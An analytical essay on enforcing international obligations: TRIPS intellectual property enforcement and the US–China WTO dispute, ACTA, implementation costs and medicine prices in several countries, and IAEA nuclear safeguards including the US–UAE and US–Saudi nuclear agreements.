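None of these rules requires a set number of officers or prosecutions, so a government could in theory grant the powers and hardly use them. But its partner is likely to notice. Biadgleng and Maur (2011) found in *The Influence of Preferential Trade Agreements on the Implementation of Intellectual Property* that partners often have some right, in law or in practice, to oversee how such agreements are implemented.

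The oversight can begin before an agreement takes effect. The American law that approved the Central American agreement let it take effect only for countries that the president judged to have taken the necessary measures. *Stronger IP Enforcement Finds A Home In Bilateral Trade Agreements* (Mara, 2009) quotes Santiago Roca of ESAN University in Lima on a similar experience in Peru. Peru's Congress had passed laws to carry out the softer 2007 version of its agreement, but the USTR did not let the agreement start until Peru had changed several decrees in January 2009. Roca said the changes took back some of what the 2007 amendments had gained.

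### The United States against China

The most important test of the TRIPS enforcement rules was DS362, a case the United States brought against China in April 2007. A panel reported in January 2009, and WTO members adopted its report that March.

The United States challenged three parts of Chinese law. China denied copyright to works its censors had banned. The United States said China's customs rules made officers try to give away, sell or auction counterfeit goods before destroying them. Chinese law also treated counterfeiting and piracy as crimes only above certain quantities. The challenge to these thresholds mattered most to American companies.

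*WTO Panel Report on Consistency of Chinese Intellectual Property Standards*, a commentary published by the American Society of International Law, gives 500 copies of a DVD and about $7,000 worth of counterfeit goods as examples of China's thresholds for criminal prosecution. Below these thresholds, the authorities could impose administrative fines but could not prosecute. The United States argued that this created a safe harbour for commercial pirates, citing the example of a trader with 499 copies.

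The claim depended on the meaning of "on a commercial scale" in Article 61, the TRIPS rule on criminal penalties. The United States first read the phrase to cover everyone who infringes to make money, and later excluded trivial cases. China said it meant infringement of a significant magnitude. The WTO panel rejected both readings. It pointed out that the United States had proposed "wilful and commercial" in 1988, and that the negotiators had settled on a phrase about size instead.

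The panel defined commercial scale as "the magnitude or extent of typical or usual commercial activity" for a given product in a given market. The threshold for criminal penalties could therefore be low for luxury watches, which a normal shop sells one at a time, and much higher for DVDs.

Because the United States had accepted a relative standard, it had to prove what was typical in China for at least one product, and then show that the Chinese threshold was above it. Its evidence included newspaper articles, such as a *San Francisco Chronicle* report on a wholesale mall with 30,000 stores. The WTO panel called the information "too little and too random". An industry report listed what officials had seized in raids on shops, but the number of discs on a shop's shelves on the day of a raid doesn't show how much it normally sells.

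China submitted census figures showing that its threshold of 50,000 yuan equaled 0.84 percent of the average retail business's yearly revenue, but 29 percent of the average for household traders, the smallest category of retailer. Whether the threshold looks tiny or substantial therefore depends on which sellers are considered typical. The panel found these figures too general to settle the matter. It also noticed more specific information on prices and markets in the American exhibits, but refused to use it to make the United States' case because the United States hadn't relied on it for this claim.

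The main claim failed for lack of proof. As ASIL stresses, the panel did not find that China's thresholds complied with TRIPS, and a better-prepared complainant could try again. The commentary also identifies a practical problem with the panel's test, which is that a legislature using thresholds would have to set a separate one for every product and market, or a single one low enough for all of them.

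The United States did better on the other claims. The panel ruled that China could ban a book but could not deny it copyright for that reason. It also ruled that customs could not normally auction counterfeit goods after only removing the trademark. But it rejected the wider complaint about destroying seized goods, partly because Chinese customs had destroyed 57.5 percent of them by value. Intellectual Property Watch's *Parties Accept WTO Dispute Settlement Report On China IP Protection* (2009) reported that both governments said the panel had backed them. China amended its copyright law and customs rules in 2010.

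China relied on the sentence in Article 1.1 of TRIPS that leaves members free to choose how they implement the agreement. The WTO panel replied that members may choose the method but may not apply a lower standard. However, because what counts as "commercial scale" depends on the local market, two countries can meet the same minimum with quite different laws.

Oddly, China cited American free trade agreements as evidence of how WTO members understood Article 61 of TRIPS. The panel said this evidence was too narrow to show a common practice and did not imply any agreement about the article's meaning. The ruling helps countries that have stayed out of such deals by making it harder to argue that a few countries' added obligations have changed what TRIPS requires of everyone.

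The panel also called Article 41.5 an important part of the balance in the enforcement rules. China had warned that low thresholds would force it to divert police and courts. The United States answered that it was not claiming that members had to prosecute every case. Most of the money goes to prosecutions, but the panel ruled only on which acts a member must make criminal, not on how many it must prosecute.

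The panel had said that members must give customs officials the authority to destroy counterfeit goods, but need not make them use it. In January 2020, after almost two years of pressure from rising tariffs, China signed a trade agreement with the United States that included enforcement duties TRIPS litigation had not produced. Both countries agreed that customs would destroy counterfeit and pirated goods except in exceptional circumstances, and the United States declared that its own rules already did the equivalent. China also promised to refer cases to the criminal authorities whenever there was reasonable suspicion of a crime.

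### The Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement

While the China case was under way, the United States and Japan were leading talks on a separate enforcement treaty, the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement (ACTA). The talks ran from 2008 to 2010 and also included the European Union, Australia, Canada, Mexico, Morocco, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea and Switzerland. China, India and Brazil did not take part, but many people expected wealthy countries to press them to join later.

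The United States had just lost in Geneva on the question of what counts as "commercial scale". ACTA defined the term to include at least acts carried out as commercial activities for direct or indirect economic advantage. Under that definition, the trader with 499 pirated DVDs would be a criminal, and nobody would need to prove what a typical Chinese shop sells.

The treaty would also have required members to let customs officers act on their own initiative against both imports and exports, and to let prosecutors act without a complaint in appropriate cases. In civil cases, members would have had to offer owners fixed damages or one of two alternatives. Another chapter covered infringement on the internet. ACTA kept the TRIPS rule on the distribution of resources, so it would have expanded the authorities' powers without explicitly requiring a larger budget. But it would also have required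 members to encourage specialised expertise in their enforcement agencies, which a poor country could hardly do without spending money.

The negotiators kept drafts of the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement (ACTA) secret until April 2010, and leaks had made people suspicious by then. In early 2012 large protests took place in Poland and other European countries, and an online petition against ACTA eventually collected about 2.8 million signatures. On 4 July 2012 the European Parliament rejected the treaty by 478 votes to 39, with 165 abstentions.

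Opponents in the Parliament thought the text was too vague. They feared it would push internet companies into policing their users, and that the border rules could delay legitimate generic medicines. The final text excluded patents from the border rules, but a dispute over similar drug names could still have stopped a shipment. The European Commission insisted that ACTA would not change European law and asked the Parliament to wait for an opinion from the Court of Justice.

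The Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement (ACTA) failed because voters in the European Union, one of the stronger parties, saw a threat to their own freedoms. The cost to poorer countries' police and customs played little part in the European Parliament's vote. Only Japan ratified the treaty, which needed six ratifications to take effect.

The attempt to redefine "commercial scale" continued in the Trans-Pacific Partnership, which defined the term to include at least acts carried out for commercial advantage or financial gain, and some significant copyright infringement that makes no money. The eleven countries that went ahead without the United States kept this rule. It now applies to Vietnam, Malaysia and Peru, none of which had negotiated ACTA.

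### What it costs to set up the system

The best-known estimates of implementation costs come from the World Bank in the late 1990s. In *Implementation of Uruguay Round commitments*, Finger and Schuler treated the reforms the Uruguay Round required as investment projects, since they involved buying equipment and training people as well as passing laws. They looked up what similar projects had cost. Mexico had spent more than $30 million on an agency to administer its industrial property laws. A project to improve Indonesia's intellectual property rules cost about $15 million, and one to train Brazilian officials cost about $4 million.

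Their most quoted figure, $150 million per country, is the combined cost of three agreements, on intellectual property (TRIPS), customs valuation, and food safety and plant and animal health, not the cost of TRIPS alone. According to *WTO's Special Burden on Less Developed Countries*, an article in the Cato Institute's journal, the sum was larger than the yearly development budget of eight of the twelve least developed countries for which figures were available.

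This comparison probably overstates the problem. The projects were mostly in middle-income countries, and some went further than the WTO agreements required. Chad would not need an agency the size of Mexico's. Least developed countries have also had their deadline for complying with TRIPS extended repeatedly, so many have not had to spend the money yet.

UNCTAD had published much lower estimates in 1996, based on what individual governments expected. Bangladesh expected to spend about $250,000 on drafting new laws and more than $1.1 million a year on courts, equipment and enforcement, not counting training. Chile expected to spend about $718,000 once and $837,000 a year. The officials who made these forecasts may have had little idea how many cases would arrive. Still, both countries expected the yearly cost to be higher than the one-time cost, so a one-time grant would not have covered much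 of the total.

Who pays also depends on the institution. A patent office can charge fees, and in a developing country foreign applicants pay most of them. Mara quotes Sanya Reid Smith of Third World Network, who said that Vietnam received fifteen times as many patent applications after joining the Patent Cooperation Treaty, an international filing system. The increase brought much more work, but also more fees. Police and criminal courts have no comparable income and must compete with schools and hospitals for tax money.

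These estimates leave out the other work that patent examiners could be doing. That loss may matter more in a small country, which may have only a few lawyers and engineers who understand patents.

### What rich countries owed, and what they delivered

The help that developed members must give under Article 67 of TRIPS includes assistance with drafting laws to protect intellectual property rights and prevent their abuse, support for the relevant offices and agencies, and training for their staff.

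This duty is very hard to enforce. It arises only on request and on terms that the donor accepts. The help doesn't have to match the cost of implementation, so a donor that pays for one seminar has arguably complied.

Developed members report their activities to the Council for TRIPS every year. The reports describe training courses, study visits, legal advice and computer systems for patent offices, but they often give no cost for an activity or combine it with other aid. As a result, nobody can easily total what donors have spent and compare it with what recipients needed. When WTO members extended the deadline for least developed countries in 2005, they asked these countries to list their priority needs. Sierra Leone and Uganda submitted the first lists in 2007, and least developed countries were still asking for more help years later.

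The advice could also make implementation more expensive. In *The Implementation Game* (2008), Carolyn Deere gives the example of the African Intellectual Property Organization, a group of mainly French-speaking countries that share one intellectual property law. The group revised that law in 1999 with help from WIPO and French experts. The new version applied the TRIPS standards, and in places exceeded them, even though most members were least developed countries with years of their exemption left. Donors tend to know their own laws best, and a patent office that relies on them for training has its own reasons to favour a larger system.

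Article 67 covers institutions and training, but not the increase in a health ministry's drug bill when generics arrive later. That increase can be much larger than the cost of running a patent office.

### Dearer medicines in Jordan, Guatemala and Colombia

Trade ministries usually negotiate the rules on drug patents and test data, but health ministries and patients pay for them. El Said (2010), in *Public health related TRIPS-plus provisions in bilateral trade agreements*, a guide for the Middle East and neighbouring countries, says that health ministries there took hardly any part in the trade talks and that most lacked the staff to analyse what the rules would do. Lindstrom (2010), in *Scaling Back TRIPS-Plus*, similarly found serious costs in Asia and the Pacific for groups that were not represented in the negotiations.

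The costs are hard to measure because researchers can observe what a country paid for its medicines but have to estimate what it would have paid under the old rules. A rise in spending alone is weak evidence that the new rules raised costs, since inflation, exchange rates and newer, better drugs can also increase spending.

Jordan, an early case, joined the WTO in 2000, and its free trade agreement with the United States took effect in December 2001. In *All Costs, No Benefits* (2007), the charity Oxfam examined 103 medicines that foreign companies had launched in Jordan since 2001 without a patent there. At least 79 percent had no generic competitor, which Oxfam attributed to exclusive rights over test data. It estimated the extra spending at between $6.3 million and $22 million from 2002 to mid-2006. Even the higher figure is less than a dollar per Jordanian per year, but patients who needed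 these drugs paid far more.

Oxfam was campaigning against these rules, and its estimate depends on whether generic companies were ready to enter the market. Some would not have entered, because Jordan is a small market and some of the drugs had low sales. Oxfam also reported that medicine prices had risen by 20 percent since 2001. However, the Jordanian dinar is tied to the dollar, and the euro rose by about 40 percent against the dollar between 2001 and 2006. That alone would have made European medicines much more expensive in Jordan.

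A later study by Ryan Abbott and several Jordanian colleagues, *The Price of Medicines in Jordan* (2012), compared private-market sales in 1999 and 2004. It estimated that delayed generic entry cost about $18 million in 2004, several times Oxfam's figure for an average year. The estimate is higher partly because the study covered stronger intellectual property protection as a whole, including patents. Two years of data can't separate the effects of the trade agreement from those of WTO membership, and one of the study's authors represented Jordan's generic drug manufacturers.

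Ellen Shaffer and Joseph Brenner's article *A Trade Agreement's Impact on Access to Generic Drugs* (2009) looked at which medicines had exclusive rights in Guatemala and compared their prices with those of unprotected drugs for the same conditions. Some protected drugs cost many times as much. The article also found that the rules had removed some generics from the market and kept others out, and that some drugs would face generic competition in the United States before they did in Guatemala.

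The evidence on individual drugs is persuasive, especially where the authorities had withdrawn or refused a generic. The price comparison is weaker. A new insulin may cost more than an old one partly because it works better, and the price of a generic copy of the old drug doesn't show what a generic copy of the new one would have cost. The study also doesn't show how much Guatemala's total spending rose.

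Guatemala's rules had also changed several times before the trade agreement took effect. Its Congress repealed exclusivity for test data in late 2004 and restored it in early 2005, after the United States made clear that the repeal threatened the agreement. A treaty can therefore be costly even if it adds nothing to a country's present law, because the country can no longer repeal that law if it proves expensive.

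Colombia has a longer record because it introduced five years of exclusivity by decree in 2002, a decade before its own agreement with the United States took effect. In 2012 the Colombian research foundation IFARMA estimated that the decree had raised spending on medicines by about $396 million between 2003 and 2011. Nine years of sales is a better basis for an estimate than two, but the foundation favours wider access to generics. Its method, like Oxfam's, also assumes that competitors would have entered and pushed prices down, so the total depends heavily on how many would have entered and how soon.

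### Studies that found small effects or benefits

Research on India shows that predictions can differ widely from what happens. Before India introduced patents on medicines in 2005, Shubham Chaudhuri, Pinelopi Goldberg and Panle Jia studied a group of antibiotics called fluoroquinolones. Their 2006 paper estimated that India would lose about $305 million a year if patents removed all domestic versions from the market. Consumers would bear most of the loss, while foreign companies would gain only about $20 million in profit if price controls stayed in place.

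A decade later, Mark Duggan, Craig Garthwaite and Aparajita Goyal examined the patents' effects. Because the Indian patent office decided on different drugs at different times, they could compare prices before and after each decision with those of drugs still waiting for one. In their 2016 paper, they found that a patent raised a drug's average price by only 3 to 6 percent and had little effect on the quantity sold or the number of companies in the market. The price increase was larger for newer drugs and for those that only one company was making when the patent system began.

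These results don't contradict each other. The earlier paper simulated the removal of copies already on sale, which TRIPS never required of India. India also let many existing producers continue in return for a royalty, refused patents on minor changes to known drugs, and kept some price controls. The later study is stronger evidence of what the TRIPS minimum cost in its first years, but it cannot show the full effect on drugs invented later, which never had an Indian competitor.

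Patents may also bring new drugs to a country sooner. Iain Cockburn, Jean Lanjouw and Mark Schankerman studied the launch of 642 drugs in 76 countries between 1983 and 2002 and found that longer and broader patent protection sped up launches, while price controls delayed them. Margaret Kyle and Yi Qian, who studied 60 countries between 2000 and 2013, also found that companies were unlikely to launch a drug where it had no patent. In their data, patented drugs cost more but sold in larger quantities, and the extra cost was smaller in poorer countries.

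This is a real benefit that the studies of Jordan, Guatemala and Colombia largely leave out. Patients gain nothing from being allowed to buy a generic if nobody sells it. But a drug counts as launched even if only a few rich patients in the capital can afford it, and the launch studies deal mainly with patents rather than with the extra rules in trade agreements.

The Indian results should reassure a country that adopts only the TRIPS minimum and uses the freedom the agreement leaves. They are less reassuring for a country that has accepted exclusive rights over test data or limits on compulsory licences, because it has given up some of its means of keeping prices down.

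## Nuclear inspections: the basic agreement, the Additional Protocol and suppliers' conditions

A country that accepts stricter patent rules mostly pays for its own courts and customs officers to enforce them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which has about 180 member states, instead employs nuclear inspectors itself and pays for their work from an international budget. This is partly why some proposals for governing frontier AI take the IAEA as a model.

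The minimum standard comes from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970 and covers nearly every country. The treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states the five countries that had tested a weapon before 1967: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. All other parties promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. They keep the right to peaceful nuclear energy, but must let the IAEA check that their civilian uranium and plutonium stay in civilian use.

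### The basic agreement and the gap Iraq exposed

Article III of the NPT requires each party without nuclear weapons to conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. Safeguards are the agency's checks on nuclear material, and a comprehensive agreement covers all such material in a country's peaceful activities rather than a single reactor or shipment. The agency has used the same model text since the early 1970s, so Ghana and Japan have accepted much the same duties.

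The system works like an audit. The government keeps accounts of its nuclear material and sends them to the agency, along with the design of each facility. Inspectors then visit, compare the accounts with the operator's records, count and weigh the material, and take samples. Between visits, seals and cameras show whether anyone has moved it. The aim is to notice in time if a "significant quantity" is missing. The agency sets this at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, roughly what a country would need for a first bomb.

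Such an audit is weak because it starts from what the government declares. Routine inspections cover only agreed points in places that hold nuclear material. The agency can ask for a special inspection elsewhere if it finds the government's information inadequate, but asking amounts to an accusation, and the agency has hardly ever done it. It asked North Korea for a special inspection in 1993, and North Korea refused.

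Iraq had a comprehensive agreement throughout the 1980s. Inspectors regularly visited its main research centre at Tuwaitha and found the declared material largely in order. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they discovered a large weapons programme. Iraq had been trying several ways to enrich uranium, that is, to raise its share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Some of this work took place at sites the agency had never visited, and some in buildings at Tuwaitha that were not on the inspectors' route.

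### What the Additional Protocol adds

The IAEA divided its possible reforms into those it could make under existing agreements and those that required new legal authority. The second group became the Additional Protocol, a model text that each state can add to its basic agreement. The agency's Board of Governors approved the model in 1997.

Routine inspections under the basic agreement don't reach a workshop that makes centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, because the workshop contains no nuclear material. As the Arms Control Association (2026) explains, the Additional Protocol opens such workshops to inspectors, along with research sites and uranium mines. The government must also report both imports of relevant equipment and research that involves no nuclear material. Inspectors can arrive at short notice and can visit undeclared places to resolve an inconsistency.

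Inspectors still can't go anywhere at any time. The agency normally gives 24 hours' notice, and the government may limit what inspectors see in order to protect commercial secrets, as long as they can still resolve the question they came to answer.

The protocol also lets the agency draw a broader conclusion. For a country with only the basic agreement, the agency can report that the declared nuclear material remained in peaceful use. If the country also has the protocol, the agency can report, after a good deal of checking, that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use, because it has also looked for signs of undeclared activity.

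### Why it stayed voluntary, and who has accepted it

By 1997 most of the countries concerned already had safeguards agreements in force, and the IAEA could not change them without each country's consent. Amending the NPT would have been even harder. The Additional Protocol therefore binds only the states that ratify it.

Many governments want the Additional Protocol to remain voluntary. According to Hiroshima for Peace, Brazil opposes making it the standard for the safeguards system. South Africa, which has had a protocol since 2002, supports universal adoption but still regards it as voluntary. A draft final document from an NPT review conference described joining as "the sovereign decision of any State".

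Even so, most countries have an Additional Protocol in force. The Arms Control Association, citing the IAEA, counts 144, plus Euratom, the European atomic energy community. That total includes the five nuclear-weapon states, which have their own versions. Among the 188 states without nuclear weapons, the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* counted 137 with both agreements at the end of 2024, 47 with only the basic one, and four with neither (Equatorial Guinea, Guinea, Somalia and South Sudan).

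The four with neither have no reactors, so the 47 matter more. They include Argentina, Brazil, Egypt and Saudi Arabia, which all have nuclear plants or plan to build them, and Iran, which applied the protocol under the 2015 nuclear deal and stopped in 2021. Countries can also take years to bring a protocol into force after the IAEA's Board approves it. The IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* (2024) shows that the Board approved Algeria's protocol in 2004 and Algeria signed it in 2018, but it was still not in force at the end of 2024.

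### From voluntary protocol to condition of supply

A country that wants nuclear power usually has to import its reactors, and few countries sell them. The sellers can therefore ask for more than the NPT requires. Section 123 of the U.S. Atomic Energy Act requires a cooperation agreement before the United States exports reactors or fuel. The buyer must accept IAEA inspections, physically protect the material, and get American consent before transferring or enriching it.

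Nephew (2026), in *Parsing Trump's Decision to (Maybe) Give Uranium Enrichment to Saudi Arabia*, describes these legal terms as a minimum to which successive governments added policy conditions. After the discoveries about Iran's and Libya's nuclear programmes in 2003 and 2004, the United States tried to get all the main sellers to adopt two of these conditions. One would have stopped sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology to any country that didn't already have it. (Reprocessing extracts plutonium from used fuel.) The other would have made the Additional Protocol a condition of any nuclear export.

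The United States pursued this in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 member states and sets common guidelines for nuclear exports. The group had already made comprehensive safeguards a condition for major exports in 1992. Because it decides by consensus, the United States needed every member to agree, and it got only part of what it wanted. In 2011 the members adopted a list of criteria for enrichment and reprocessing technology instead of a ban. Under these criteria, a supplier should approve a sale only if the buyer has both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol in force or, "pending this", applies suitable safeguards with the IAEA. Those safeguards may include a regional accounting arrangement.

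The rule includes the regional arrangement because of Brazil and Argentina. Since 1991 the two have inspected each other's nuclear sites through a joint agency, which also works with the IAEA, but neither has an Additional Protocol. Brazil enriches uranium and has been wary of letting inspectors see its centrifuges. Both countries belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, so unlike countries outside it they could veto its rules, and neither would approve one that barred it from buying the technology.

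The 2011 criteria are also non-binding, and they cover only the most sensitive technology. A country without an Additional Protocol can still buy an ordinary power reactor if the seller is willing.

The suppliers have relaxed their rules for a favoured customer before. India has nuclear weapons and never joined the NPT, so the 1992 condition should have kept it out of the market. The United States negotiated a cooperation agreement with India anyway and persuaded the suppliers to exempt it in 2008. India later accepted an Additional Protocol, which critics consider weak, according to the Arms Control Association.

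### The United Arab Emirates in 2009

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) accepted more conditions than any earlier customer. Its 2009 agreement with the United States forbids it to enrich uranium or reprocess fuel on its territory. If it does either, or possesses a facility to do so, the United States may end all cooperation. The UAE also had to bring an Additional Protocol into force before it could receive American nuclear exports.

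These were added obligations, since the NPT doesn't forbid enrichment. Countries disagree about whether it gives them a *right* to enrich. Article IV refers to an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, but according to the Arms Control Association, the United States has long argued that this right doesn't cover enriching uranium or reprocessing plutonium.

The UAE gave up little by agreeing. It had already announced in 2008 that it would not enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, and a country with a handful of reactors can buy fuel more cheaply than it can make it. In return, it gained considerable political trust and access to American technology. That access mattered even though the UAE ordered its four reactors from South Korea, because the Korean design used American technology and the sale needed American consent.

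Still, the UAE asked for protection in case a neighbour got a better deal. The Congressional Research Service's *Prospects for U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Energy Cooperation* (2026) quotes an Agreed Minute attached to the agreement, under which the UAE's terms "shall be no less favorable in scope and effect" than those the United States gives other countries in the Middle East. If a neighbour gets better terms, the UAE can request consultations about amending its agreement to match.

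The clause resembles a most-favoured-nation rule, but it works in the opposite direction from Article 4 of TRIPS. Article 4 adds to the burden of a country that has made a concession, while the UAE clause could reduce the UAE's burden, because the UAE could ask for the same terms if Saudi Arabia or Egypt got a softer deal. The clause is weaker than Article 4 in one respect, because the United States has to consult but the text that the Congressional Research Service quotes doesn't make the change automatic.

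American officials began calling the UAE's terms the "gold standard", and many in Congress wanted them in every later agreement. If the ratchet worked here as Drahos says it does in intellectual property, the next customers should have started from those terms. Taiwan did accept a binding ban on enrichment in its 2014 agreement. But Vietnam's agreement that year only recorded an intention to rely on the international fuel market, and Jordan wouldn't give up the option to enrich. Vietnam and Jordan could also negotiate with Russia, which was selling reactors without requiring a promise not to enrich.

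### The agreement with Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia once seemed ready to follow the UAE. In a non-binding memorandum of 2008, it said it intended to buy nuclear fuel abroad instead of enriching uranium. But by 2019 its energy minister was saying that the kingdom wanted the full fuel cycle, including enrichment. Talks with three American administrations stalled over this and the Additional Protocol.

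American law had also become stricter by then. Since 2020 Congress has barred the executive from submitting the documents needed for an agreement with a country that has no Additional Protocol, such as Saudi Arabia. But the executive can waive the bar by sending Congress a report that justifies the exception. The Trump administration did so in November 2025, and the American and Saudi energy ministers signed a thirty-year agreement in July 2026.

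As of early December 2026, the agreement was not yet in force. The administration submitted it to Congress on 24 August, but the ninety-day review began only on 14 September, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Two Senate Democrats push last-ditch effort to block Saudi nuclear deal* (2026). The review ends in mid-December. After that, the two governments can bring the agreement into force by exchanging diplomatic letters, unless both chambers vote to block it and can override a veto. The Times of Israel's *Trump's Saudi civilian nuclear deal faces US Senate vote amid Republican concerns* reported that aides expected a close Senate vote but doubted that opponents could overcome a veto.

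President Trump says he won't complete the deal unless Saudi Arabia also recognises Israel by joining the Abraham Accords. AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) points out that the text doesn't contain this condition. Saudi officials have avoided arguing about it in public.

The agreement starts with a two-year joint study of whether an enrichment plant in Saudi Arabia would make commercial sense. If the study supports one, American companies might build and run it as a "black box", without giving Saudi staff access to the technology. Davenport (2026), in *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal*, doubts that this would keep the knowledge from leaking. She also cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that if the study comes out against enrichment, Saudi Arabia may pursue it alone or with another partner after ten years. Trump's statement that the agreement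 doesn't allow enrichment is true only in the sense that it doesn't approve a plant yet.

The Arms Control Association reads the documents as permitting uranium enrichment up to 20 percent. Most power reactors use fuel enriched below 5 percent and a bomb needs about 90 percent, but enriching to 20 percent takes most of the work of getting to 90. Two side letters remain classified, so the public can't see all the terms.

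In place of the Additional Protocol, the two countries negotiated a bilateral safeguards agreement that the IAEA would carry out. The agency's Board must approve it before any joint nuclear work begins. Much of it follows the protocol closely, but it differs in where it applies.

| | Basic agreement | Additional Protocol | US–Saudi safeguards agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where inspectors may go | Places with nuclear material | Also workshops, mines and research sites without nuclear material, and undeclared places if questions arise | Only sites of US–Saudi cooperation |
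| Notice of a visit | Usually between 24 hours and a week | Usually 24 hours, or two hours if inspectors are already on site | 24 hours, or two hours if inspectors are already on site |
| What the government reports | Nuclear material and the design of facilities | Also research, relevant equipment, and plans for the next ten years | Similar information, mostly about the cooperation with the United States |

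Saudi Arabia's basic agreement, in force since 2009, still covers nuclear material everywhere else in the kingdom. But if Saudi Arabia built centrifuges in a workshop unconnected to the American project, neither agreement would give inspectors routine access to it, which is the kind of gap that Iraq used.

### Whether the Saudi terms relax the earlier conditions

The Saudi terms are weaker than the UAE's and weaker than what American governments had demanded from Saudi Arabia for more than a decade. The kingdom would not have to renounce enrichment or accept the Additional Protocol. The terms still meet the treaty minimum, since Saudi Arabia keeps its comprehensive agreement and accepts some extra inspection. An administration official also told reporters that the deal meets every requirement of the Atomic Energy Act. The United States has given up part of the obligation it had sought beyond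 the treaty minimum.

It is less clear whether the terms meet the Nuclear Suppliers Group's 2011 criteria. The United States could argue that a safeguards agreement approved by the IAEA Board is a suitable arrangement "pending" an Additional Protocol. But "pending" implies that a protocol is coming, and Saudi Arabia has refused one. According to the Arms Control Association, the official assessment that accompanied the agreement doesn't discuss the question.

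In the Atlantic Council's *What to know about the new US-Saudi nuclear deal*, Jennifer Gordon defends the deal, arguing that Saudi Arabia was going to buy reactors from somebody and that American involvement brings influence over the programme that Russian or Chinese involvement would not. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, has called the inspection provisions satisfactory. Matthew Kroenig, in the same Atlantic Council article, supports closer ties with Riyadh but thinks allowing enrichment would be a mistake. The United States has long discouraged enrichment even in friendly countries such as South Korea.

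The argument about competitors is strong for reactors. Saudi Arabia had asked four companies to bid for its first two reactors, and they were Russian, Chinese, French and South Korean. If Saudi Arabia walked away from a deal with the United States, American firms would lose contracts worth tens of billions of dollars and the kingdom would still get its power stations. The United States was hardly the stronger party here, on the definition used for the other cases.

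The argument is weaker for enrichment. Russia, China, France and South Korea belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose 2011 criteria discourage them from selling enrichment technology to a country without the protocol. The criteria are not binding, so one of them might have sold it anyway, but none had publicly offered to. The United States has never supplied enrichment technology under such an agreement. If it now does so, other sellers will find the criteria easier to ignore.

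If the Saudi agreement takes effect, the UAE could be the first country to ask for softer terms, because its Agreed Minute lets it request consultations about removing its own ban on enrichment. It may not want to, since it has no pressing need to enrich uranium. But its promise not to enrich, which the United States once treated as a model for the region, would then depend on the UAE's preferences rather than on its treaty.

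### Who pays for inspections

The IAEA's regular budget was somewhat over €400 million a year in the mid-2020s. The agency spent more than a third of it, roughly €160 million, on nuclear verification, which involves checking civilian nuclear material around the world. A few rich members, above all the United States, add voluntary contributions worth tens of millions of euros.

Members must fund the regular budget through assessed contributions, which follow the United Nations scale and so depend mainly on national income. The United States pays about a quarter. A country's share doesn't depend on how often inspectors visit it, so Denmark, which has no nuclear power stations, helps pay for inspections in Japan.

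Poorer members pay little. The United Nations scale caps the share of a least developed country at 0.01 percent, or €16,000 a year on €160 million. Since the 1970s, many developing countries have also had a discount on the safeguards part of the budget, an arrangement that diplomats in Vienna call shielding. The discount is shrinking because members agreed around 2000 to phase it out gradually.

The discount partly answered the complaint that poor countries were paying for a service they hardly used. Many had joined the IAEA for its help with cancer treatment, crops and water, which members fund mostly through voluntary contributions. In 2003, rich members wanted a larger safeguards budget after nearly two decades of almost no real growth. Developing countries pressed for more technical help as well, and the deal included both.

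An added obligation can be fairly cheap to police. The IAEA estimated that applying Iran's Additional Protocol and checking its other commitments under the 2015 nuclear deal cost about €9 million a year, roughly half of it covered by voluntary contributions. This was the most intensive inspection effort in the world at the time. The protocol can even save money, because the agency often makes fewer routine visits once it has concluded that a country has no undeclared material.

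The agency also saves money by doing less in countries with very little nuclear material. They can sign a small quantities protocol, which suspends most of the procedures in the basic agreement. The original version exempted a country from reporting its material, and the agency had no practical way to check whether the country still qualified. In 2005 the Board decided that this was a weakness and approved a stricter text. According to the IAEA, 15 states still had the original version after the changes of 2024, and the agency no longer draws safeguards conclusions for them.

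The small quantities protocol was meant for poor countries, but it also suited Saudi Arabia, a rich one. Saudi Arabia kept its protocol until 2024, long after an Argentine company had begun building a research reactor there.

The inspected country bears the rest of the cost. Under the standard safeguards agreement, each side covers its own expenses. The IAEA pays for its inspectors and any additional sampling they request, and it reimburses extraordinary expenses only if it agreed to beforehand. The government has to pass nuclear laws, run an accounting system, train people to prepare the declarations and send staff to accompany inspectors. Operators pay for much of the measuring equipment and bear the cost of time lost during inspections.

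These sums are small for a country with a nuclear power programme, since a single reactor costs billions. They can be awkward for a country that has only a research laboratory and a few radioactive sources in hospitals. It may have two or three officials who understand the reporting forms, and they probably also handle radiation safety. The IAEA offers training and advice, which richer members help to fund, but a new declaration is due every year and the trained official may leave.

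This arrangement is still much better for weaker parties than the one in TRIPS. An international budget pays for most of the detection, and the richest countries pay most of that budget. They have good reason to, because a country gains from knowing that its neighbours and rivals aren't building a bomb.

### The objection that the nuclear powers face lighter duties

The countries that press hardest for stricter nuclear inspections accept much less inspection themselves. The NPT doesn't require the five recognised nuclear-weapon states to accept any. Each has made a voluntary agreement that lets the IAEA inspect certain civilian facilities, but the agency visits only a few of them. The five also have Additional Protocols, but the American one excludes anything the United States considers relevant to its national security.

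West Germany and Japan raised this objection in the 1960s, when the treaty was being negotiated. They feared that inspectors would disrupt their nuclear industries and pass on commercial secrets, while their American competitors went uninspected. In December 1967 President Lyndon Johnson offered to open American civilian facilities to the IAEA, and Britain made a similar offer. The negotiators of the standard safeguards agreement also limited routine inspections to certain strategic points. This limit reassured industrial countries but left the kind of gap that Iraq later exploited.

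The usual reply is that inspections exist to detect a secret move from civilian use to weapons, and a country that may lawfully have weapons has no need to hide that move. This is right as a matter of how to spend €160 million, because inspecting every American or Chinese power station would use up a large part of the budget and reveal almost nothing about their arsenals.

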